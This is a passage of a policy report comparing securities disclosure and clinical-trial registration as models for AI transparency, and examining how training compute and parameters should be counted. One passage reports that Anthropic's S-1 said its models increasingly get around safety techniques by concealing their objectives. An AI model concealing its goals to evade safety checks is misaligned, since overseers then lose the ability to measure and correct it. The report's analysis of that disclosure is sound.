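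The count supports the claim that companies use 8-Ks mainly to announce good news about AI. It can't show how many incidents they failed to report, because nobody has a full list of incidents. It also doesn't show that the largest technology companies make unusually few of these filings. Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9, against an average of about 4.5 for all the companies in the data. The better argument for an annual AI section is that few of the filings, from companies of any size, dealt with risk.

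### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 shows that existing rules, which have no section on AI, can make a frontier developer disclose a great deal about its finances. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. The filing also listed contracts with individual suppliers, including a set of deals that gave Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

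The October version did not give a total for these commitments, and readers who added up the parts got very different totals. Forlini estimated between $542 billion and $567 billion. Kahn estimated as much as $750 billion with chip leases included, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic filed an amendment that gave a total of about $895.4 billion, including deals signed after September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Even a compute figure in dollars depends heavily on what the company includes.

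Spending figures also reveal little about any one model. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, each dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 operations, and $9.7 billion buys about 7 × 10^27, or 70 times California's threshold. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, depending on the chips and the contracts. More importantly, the money covered every experiment, failed run and model in development over six months. An investor can see that Anthropic is spending heavily on research but cannot tell whether its largest training run used a tenth of that computing or half of it.

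The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 ran to about 94 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes warnings rarely seen in a prospectus. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. It also disclosed that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine it. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

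Few companies would volunteer that last admission in an advertisement. They disclose such risks in a prospectus partly to limit their liability, since investors who lose money have a weaker case if the prospectus warned them of what went wrong. The same incentive encourages companies to list all conceivable dangers without ranking or quantifying them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. In his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

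The filings did disclose new information on that subject. In the November amendment, according to Rijo, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a further amendment on 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Investors learned of this conclusion before the shares went on sale, but they did not get a measurement that they could compare with another developer's.

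The S-1 appears to contain no training compute figure, parameter count or evaluation results for any Claude model. No SEC form has a line item for them. Anthropic publishes test results in its system cards, but those results do not go through the certification and audit that its accounts do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Securities law protects investors, whose interests overlap only partly with the public's. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most that amount. Their expected loss is $1 billion, and the other $9 billion falls on people outside the company. A prospectus could therefore describe the shareholders' risk perfectly and still omit nine-tenths of the expected harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words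 on AI’s risks to investors*, argues for a second prospectus addressed to the public. That would require a new law, because the current one gives a company no reason to describe harm that won't affect its finances.

Private companies are also exempt from most of these rules. They must not defraud their investors, but they don't have to file annual reports or 8-Ks. A company with enough shareholders must register even if it never lists its shares. Strauss and colleagues describe how the 2012 JOBS Act raised the threshold from 500 shareholders to either 2,000 or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. Employees paid in shares don't count, and an investment vehicle that pools money from hundreds of people can count as one shareholder. The proposal would count the people behind such vehicles and require a company to register once it had raised, for example, $1 billion privately.

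When Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were private. Anthropic has since listed, as has SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. OpenAI has not, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that its listing is expected next year. The public learned of OpenAI's audited 2025 results, including an operating loss of $20.92 billion, only because a journalist obtained them, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts. An AI law can cover private companies by using compute or revenue to decide who must disclose, as California's does. SEC reporting would not by itself reveal much about OpenAI's models. Google and Amazon have been listed for decades, yet both were among the companies that scored zero for basic model information in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

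The audit is the hardest part of securities law to copy for AI. American companies follow a common body of accounting rules refined over decades. An auditor who doubts a figure for computing costs can compare it with invoices, contracts and bank records, and a second auditor should reach much the same answer. Nothing comparable exists for most AI evaluations, where the score depends on how well the testers elicit the model's capabilities. An executive could honestly certify a low score from a weak test, and an auditor could confirm that the testers had followed their procedure, even if the model was more dangerous than the report suggested.

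Training compute is much closer to an accounting figure. Developers have records of which chips they used and for how long, and their suppliers have matching bills. An auditor could use these documents once a regulator had decided which training runs to include.

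## How does clinical trial registration work, and how well is it obeyed?

An auditor can't tell from invoices whether an AI developer ran ten safety tests and published only the best three. Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem, selective reporting, for decades. A drug company that runs several trials and publishes only the favourable ones misleads doctors even if every published figure is true. The main remedy is registration, which could also be a model for AI evaluations. Researchers use a public database to record a trial and what it will measure before they know the result, so outsiders can notice if the result never appears.

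### How hidden results led to registration

The United States opened its public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, mainly to help seriously ill patients find experimental treatments. A lawsuit in June 2004 helped turn it into a check on drug companies. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in America as Paxil. He alleged that the company had run at least five trials in children and teenagers but published only one. According to the complaint, the unpublished trials had failed to show that the drug worked better than a placebo, and some of the data pointed to a higher risk of suicidal behaviour. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled within three months, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its trial results online.

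Trials of antidepressants other than paroxetine also went unpublished. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* describes a review of newer antidepressants that combined five published studies with six unpublished ones, which the reviewers obtained with help from Britain's medicines regulator.

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measured how much the missing trials distorted the evidence on adults. Companies seeking approval for a drug must register their supporting trials with the FDA, so the agency's files show what the journals left out. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that the FDA's review process also leaves companies less room to manipulate the analysis. Turner and colleagues (2008) took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from those files and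 searched for the matching journal articles.

FDA reviewers judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only three were published as failures. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the benefit was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA's data, depending on the drug.

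Medical journals acted before Congress did. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that registrations rose by 73% between 20 May and 11 October that year, and that universities had the sharpest rise before the deadline.

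Editors could change behaviour this quickly because researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals, and the editors could reject an unregistered trial without an investigation or a fine. But a company that wants to bury a trial loses nothing when a journal refuses to publish it. The editors also required only registration, so a researcher could register a trial, dislike the result and never report it.

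Congress addressed this with Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, usually called FDAAA. The Act made registration compulsory for many trials and required their sponsors (the organisations or people who start and control the trials) to post the results, whether or not a journal would publish them. It left important definitions to the federal health department, which published its detailed rule in late 2016. The rule took effect in January 2017, almost ten years after the Act.

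### What sponsors must file, and when

The law covers controlled trials of the drugs, biological products (such as vaccines) and medical devices that the FDA regulates, if the trial has a link to the United States, such as an American test site. It excludes phase 1 trials, the small early studies that usually look at safety and dosage, and small feasibility studies of devices. Most registered research therefore falls outside it. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, and three colleagues report that the law covered less than 15% of registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*).

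A sponsor must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry describes the trial's design, who can take part and where it takes place. It also names the primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. For a blood pressure drug, that might be the average change in blood pressure after 12 weeks. The journals are stricter than the law and require registration by the time enrolment begins (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023, *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*).

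Sponsors can edit an entry at any time, but the registry keeps every earlier version. If a company changes its planned outcome from blood pressure after 12 weeks to blood pressure after six, anyone can find out when it did so. They have to check the earlier versions, because the main page shows only the latest. Under the 2017 rule, sponsors don't have to file a full analysis plan until they submit the results, when they have already seen the data.

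Sponsors must submit results within one year of the primary completion date, which is when researchers examine the last participant for the primary outcome. This applies even if the drug failed or the trial stopped early. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) sets out the exceptions. A company still seeking approval for its product can certify a delay of up to two more years. Sponsors can also request an extension for good cause, such as a natural disaster at a trial site, or a waiver in extraordinary circumstances.

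### Does registration make published results more honest?

Naming the primary outcome in advance stops researchers from choosing it after they have seen the data. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A useless drug tested on one outcome has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. If researchers test it on ten unrelated outcomes and can choose the primary one afterwards, they have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding a significant result to report.

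*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published later, which researchers had registered in advance. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a registered primary outcome, researchers could have presented some of these as successes.

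Comparing two periods can't prove that registration caused the fall, because other changes around 2000 could have caused it too. By then, heart patients were getting better standard care, including statins, so a new treatment had less room to help. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. A fairer test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period.

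Decker and Ottaviani came closer to that test. They collected 10,120 p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce a result, for the primary outcomes of 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Among trials that sponsors registered late, the number of results jumped just past the threshold for significance, which suggests that researchers had adjusted their analyses to get there or withheld results that fell short. Trials registered in advance showed no jump. The difference persisted between trials from the same sponsor. This is better evidence than a comparison of two periods, although researchers who register on time may simply be more careful. Decker and Ottaviani also cite an earlier study that found no evidence that the journals' condition had reduced publication bias.

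Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved since Turner's first study. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. Journal articles accurately reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials, a much better record than for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' benefit by about half as much as before. But they accurately reported all 15 successful trials, so some bias remained.

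Registration also lets outsiders compare a trial's plan with the published article and catch researchers who switched outcomes. The COMPare project at Oxford University did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre et al., 2019). On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The team found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 trials and sent a letter about each to the journal that published it. The journals published 23 of these letters.

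All five journals had endorsed reporting standards that require authors to declare such changes. Editors can easily check that a trial has a registration number. Comparing an article with the original plan takes much more work, and COMPare's results suggest that editors often didn't do it.

### How many sponsors report their results?

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, were the first to fully assess compliance with the 2017 rule. They downloaded the whole registry, used the rule's own criteria to identify trials with results due by September 2019, and left out doubtful cases. Of the 4,209 remaining trials, sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722, late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

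*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) covers trials that ended before the rule existed. Mughal and colleagues (2025) compared compliance in trials before and after the rule, and SRA International's *Optimizing ClinicalTrials.gov Processes for Research Administrators* (2026) summarises their results. The newest compliance figure comes from an internal analysis that the FDA (2026) announced in April.

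| Trials studied | Results within one year | Results later or at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: 13,327 trials that ended from 2008 to August 2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% at any time |
| DeVito and colleagues: 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% at any time |
| Mughal and colleagues: before the 2017 rule | 8.3% | 40.8% within three years |
| Mughal and colleagues: after the 2017 rule | 23.2% | 49.2% within three years |
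| FDA: trials very likely to be covered and past their deadline, 2026 | Not published | 70.4% at any time |

These studies counted different sets of trials, so the rows do not form a single trend. Anderson and colleagues, for example, included some trials that the law did not cover, because the registry then lacked the information to exclude them. The FDA did not disclose the period it examined. Even so, reporting has clearly improved since the law's early years, though sponsors have posted no results for about three in ten of the trials whose results the FDA thinks are due.

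Companies comply better than universities and government bodies. DeVito and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government had the lowest rate of any class of sponsor, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. France has a similar gap. Of the trials completed there in 2021, registries had results within three years for 69% of private ones but only 21% of public ones (Prescrire, 2026, *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?*).

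Experience seems to matter even more than the type of sponsor. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Big companies usually have dedicated staff to file these reports, while a university researcher may file one only every few years.

### Why the penalties have had little force

The Act allows substantial fines, which the FDA set out in a March 2026 letter to the drug company Duchesnay. A sponsor can be fined up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day it leaves them uncorrected after a formal notice and a 30-day grace period. Both limits rise with inflation. The FDA sends a preliminary notice before the formal one, which gives the sponsor 30 days before further review.

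The daily fine therefore starts 30 days after the formal notice, not when a sponsor misses its deadline. A sponsor that is three years late owes no daily fine if it submits its results on the 29th day after the notice. If it waits 130 days, it could owe $1 million for the last 100 of them. A sponsor that expects no formal notice has little financial reason to submit its results on time.

Very few sponsors ever received a preliminary notice from the FDA. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reports that Ramachandran and colleagues at Yale used a public records request to obtain the notices. They received 58, which the agency had sent between 2013 and April 2021 in two waves separated by years of inactivity. The first formal notice went to Acceleron Pharma, which had finished its trial in June 2017 and whose results were due a year later. The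 FDA sent Acceleron a preliminary notice in July 2020 and the formal notice in April 2021.

By April 2026, the FDA had listed 232 preliminary and eight formal notices of noncompliance, according to King & Spalding. As of July 2026, the FDA's public *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on noncompliance, where it lists penalties, showed no fines.

The few notices that the FDA sent seem to have worked. Among the 57 early preliminary notices about missing results, the median time to submission was 22 days. The FDA did not choose these sponsors at random, so the rest might respond more slowly. Califf and colleagues cite the success of the notices in defence of the FDA's gradual approach, and they argue that the agency must weigh this work against its other duties to protect patients. But the same evidence supports sending many more notices, since they cost little to send and most of the sponsors that broke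 the law never got one.

Disputes over which trials the law covers also slowed enforcement. For the ten years before the detailed rule, sponsors and researchers could reasonably disagree about the Act's meaning. In February 2020, a federal court decided in *Seife v. HHS* that the government had interpreted the Act too narrowly. After the ruling, some trial records that had counted as compliant could be marked noncompliant, according to Certara's *New FDA Guidance on Penalties Relating to ClinicalTrials.gov*. Even under the clearer rule, outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a trial is covered because the registry doesn't disclose whether it belongs to a drug or device application. The FDA can see this information, but it must gather evidence that a trial is covered before it acts.

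Officials and lawyers disagree about why sponsors fail to report. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the April 2026 figures, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, say that in their experience as lawyers most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who should file. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists.

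Both explanations are probably right, for different trials. In *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, Fagan argues that large companies may hide results for commercial reasons, while academics fail to report because the grant has run out and the staff have left. Fagan estimates that preparing the results takes about 40 hours and costs a few thousand dollars. He would keep the threat of fines for valuable late-stage trials and pay small sponsors $3,000 to $5,000 to submit their results.

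The poor record of universities fits the second explanation. DeVito and colleagues found that companies are more likely than universities to report by the deadline, but that once a trial is overdue, a company's results are more likely to stay missing. This fits the first explanation, since it could mean that companies report routine results promptly and withhold unfavourable ones, although the study did not test whether the missing results were unfavourable.

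Public tracking has partly made up for weak enforcement. The FDA doesn't publish a running measure of compliance, but *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a site run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford, does so using the registry's own data. It names overdue trials, ranks sponsors and estimates the fines that the government could have imposed. The institute was still updating the site in November 2026. This tracking is possible because sponsors file dates in a standard form and are legally responsible for keeping them accurate. A sponsor whose own entry shows a missed deadline therefore can't excuse it by arguing that the entry was wrong.

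### What the FDA and NIH did in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently paid more attention to the law. George Tidmarsh, a co-author of the January 2025 study by Mughal and colleagues, became head of the agency's drug centre later that year. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, he promised to hold sponsors accountable. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not passed the registry's quality checks. A reminder is a step milder than a preliminary notice. The FDA also now publishes its preliminary notices, as the campaign group UAEM had asked.

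Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent formal notices to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Duchesnay had tested a drug for nausea in pregnant teenagers. In a preliminary notice in March, the FDA acknowledged that the company had entered results in the registry's system in 2022 but had never completed the submission. That looks more like carelessness than concealment, but doctors still couldn't see the results. The formal notice came about seven months after the preliminary one.

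The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has a simpler penalty. It can withhold grant money, much as the journals withheld publication in 2005, but it has been reluctant to do so. A government inspector found that about half of the NIH-funded trials it examined from 2019 and 2020 had not reported on time, and that the NIH had let some late researchers start new trials (Heidt, *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results*). The NIH's own policy extends registration and reporting to every trial it funds, including those outside the 2007 Act, but a 2025 notice continued an indefinite delay in enforcing it for some basic research on human volunteers (NIH, *Policy and Regulation on ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting*). Those researchers must still register and report, but they can use public platforms other than ClinicalTrials.gov.

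## How should training compute and parameters be counted?

Training compute has no settled definition, unlike a drug trial's completion date, which means the same thing for every sponsor, so anyone can work out whether a trial is overdue. Two honest developers could train identical models and report figures on opposite sides of California's threshold because they counted different stages of training.

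### Two ways to estimate compute

One method starts from the model. Multiply the number of active parameters (N) by the number of tokens in the training data (D), and then by six:

C = 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations.

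The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the developer used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 130 days (about 11.2 million seconds). The total is again about 9 × 10^25 operations.

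The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method. The two methods use different records, so a large gap between their results suggests a mistake. One likely mistake is using the chip speed for the wrong numerical precision. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but put the 16-bit peak speed into the formula would report about half the true figure. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations" and makes no reduction for low-precision ones.

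Compute counts can also differ because developers sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory, then calculate them again when needed. If they repeat the whole prediction step, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission lets developers leave the repeated operations out of their count.

The formula based on the model can also underestimate training compute. It omits the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the same document, which is small for short documents but grows with their length. For a model that represents each token as a list of 16,000 numbers, training on passages of 200,000 tokens would make this work large enough to roughly double the total. The Commission limits the formula to models that are large relative to the length of their input, but it measures size by the number of parameters when it should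 use the length of the list. As a result, practically every language model passes the test.

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. If a developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the actual figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. This margin is reasonable for a forecast, which a developer may need to notify the Commission before training is finished, but generous for a finished run, when the developer has complete logs. SB 53's definition specifies neither a method nor a margin.

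### Which computing counts?

Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10^25 model then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well. The model generates 11 trillion tokens of attempts. Generating each token takes only two operations per parameter, so this step uses 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The developer then trains the model on the best 3 trillion tokens, which takes the full six operations per parameter for each token and uses 9 × 10^24. Together these steps add 2 × 10^25 and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above California's threshold. If the developer left out the generation step, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

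SB 53 explicitly includes compute used for reinforcement learning. This most naturally includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts, though the law doesn't spell this out. Under the European Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would include generating the attempts. The Commission applies this rule to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, but to decide whether a smaller model is general-purpose at all, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

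| Compute used for | California's SB 53 | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly available | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not mentioned | Excluded |
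| Training reward models, which score answers | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Training weights that the developer merges or reuses | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Evaluations and attempts to break safeguards | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. It excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, since developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

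Merging means combining the weights of several trained models into one. If a developer used 6 × 10^24 operations to train each of two models and then averaged their weights, the merged model's training compute would count as 1.2 × 10^25 operations and cross the EU threshold.

It is harder to say whether fine-tuning after release counts. SB 53 includes "any subsequent" fine-tuning, so a model released at 9.5 × 10^25 would become a frontier model after six updates of 10^24 each. The AI Act's explanation of cumulative compute refers to work done before deployment, but the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model and expects the company to keep its documentation current.

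Excluding failed experiments makes sense if the figure is meant to describe one model, but less so for readers who want to know how much compute a company needs to make progress. For example, IBM's final pre-training run accounted for only a fifth of the compute used for Granite 3 8B. A filing could list total research compute separately from the figure for any one model.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose counting all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. The advantage over a fixed list of what to include is that compute used for new kinds of training counts from the start, and developers have to make the case for leaving it out. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they drew partly on informal conversations with employees,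 because developers disclose little about how they train reasoning models. Any list of exclusions written on that basis will need regular revision.

### Why one parameter count is not enough

Many large models use a mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of separate blocks, called "experts", and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model might have 2 trillion parameters in total but use 500 billion for each token.

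Both counts are correct, but either can mislead. The active count determines how much computing each token takes. Putting the total into the compute formula would give 3.6 × 10^26, four times the true figure. (The Commission's version of the formula does use total parameters, but the guidelines apply it only to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.) The total determines how much memory the model needs. At one byte per parameter, this model would need 2 terabytes, but a reader who saw only the active count would expect half a terabyte.

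The AI Act requires developers to report the "number of parameters" without specifying which parameters to count. A filing should give the total, the number active for each token and the number of bits used to store each parameter. If the active number varies from token to token, the developer should report the average and the range. Some products switch between a large model for hard questions and a small one for easy ones. The developer should list each model separately, because a single figure for the product would not describe either model.

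### How could a developer stay under a threshold?

The simplest way to evade a compute threshold would be to divide one training run into stages. A developer could declare a model finished after 9 × 10^25 operations, apply another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, and present the result as a new model that took only 2 × 10^25 operations to train. SB 53 and the European Commission both prevent this by adding the later training to the earlier run.

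Neither California's threshold nor the Commission's rule on merging clearly covers a product made of several models. Suppose a developer trains one model for code and another for science, using 6 × 10^25 operations each, and puts both behind the same chat window. Each model is below California's threshold, but their total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above it. The Commission's rule would not apply, since the developer never combined the weights. Requiring developers to report the total for all models in a product would reveal this kind of splitting. Developers may have little reason to split training this way, though, because two smaller models will often be worse than one large one.

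Distillation is more promising for a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny. The developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the 1.1 × 10^26 model is the teacher, and it generates 20 trillion tokens to train a student with 50 billion parameters. Training the student takes only 6 × 10^24 operations. Generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10^25, because the teacher has ten times as many active parameters. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data adds those operations to the student's total, raising it from below the EU threshold to 2.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

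The student is far below California's threshold either way. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models that a company deploys, so the company could use the teacher internally and sell the student without publishing a report on either.

The Commission's position on teacher models is unclear. The annex to its guidelines excludes the compute used to train them, but the main text lists distillation among the ways a company may develop a single "model", and treats everything the company does after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, reads the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when a developer distils a smaller version. The two passages may be compatible if the exclusion is meant only for another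 company's teacher model, but the annex does not say so.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would close the gap, but a model small enough to run on a phone could then count as a frontier model because of its teacher, regardless of what it could do. It would be better to require a separate line for the teacher's compute, and to require a report on the student if the same company or an affiliate trained both. If the teacher belonged to someone else, the student's developer may not know the teacher's compute, but it could name the teacher.

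Companies might also avoid the threshold by splitting training between affiliates. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when deciding who is a *large* developer, but its definition of a frontier developer does not mention their compute. On a literal reading, one company could train a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company could train it further with another 2 × 10^25. The final model would be above the threshold, but neither company would be a frontier developer. A court might well reject such an obvious evasion. A legislature could prevent the dispute by counting all the compute used to produce a model's weights, whoever paid for it, and by combining the compute of affiliates. It would then need an exemption for unrelated companies that make small changes to someone else's model, because otherwise a start-up that fine-tuned a model for a week could take on a frontier developer's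 duties.

None of these rules stops a developer from estimating a little low. With a 30% margin, a developer could report 7.7 × 10^25 operations for a model that took slightly more than 10^26. A duty to file only the compute figure could therefore start at about 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

### Does compute still track capability?

The case for regulating by compute was always practical. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating particular capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn of these only after a developer has trained the model. A developer can estimate compute in advance. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. But Belfield assumes that more compute will continue to produce better models, and accepts that major improvements in algorithms or in distributed training (spreading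 a run across many sites) would weaken the case.

Algorithms have improved a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between *pre-training* compute and capability has weakened. Total training compute still includes reinforcement learning, so the weaker link is partly a reason to count every stage of training.

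The compute a model uses when it runs is a bigger problem, because no training figure includes it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The 500-billion-parameter model needs about 10^15 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 10^18 to write a million. It may solve a problem using a million tokens that it fails using 1,000, although its training compute is the same.

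Better methods also make any fixed compute threshold a worse guide to a model's ability over time. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, then after two years a model as capable as one that originally took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25, and California's law would no longer cover it. But developers keep using more compute, so the same threshold would cover a growing number of models.

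Whether a legislature should raise or lower its threshold therefore depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as spending grows. Compute works fairly well for this purpose. A law meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger would have to lower the threshold as methods improve, and compute works badly here because a regulator would need to know how fast they are improving. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes how to estimate this by combining capability scores with training compute, but leading developers no longer publish the training compute figures it needs.

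### Is perplexity a better yardstick?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated an alternative. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, where lower is better. Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

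Pachocki also released OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. OpenAI expects even a small further drop, to between 0.68 and 0.70, to bring more "transformative capabilities".

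The proposal went beyond disclosure. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measures, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can* that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up.

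Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pre-training methods as well as larger training runs. In a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better" because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

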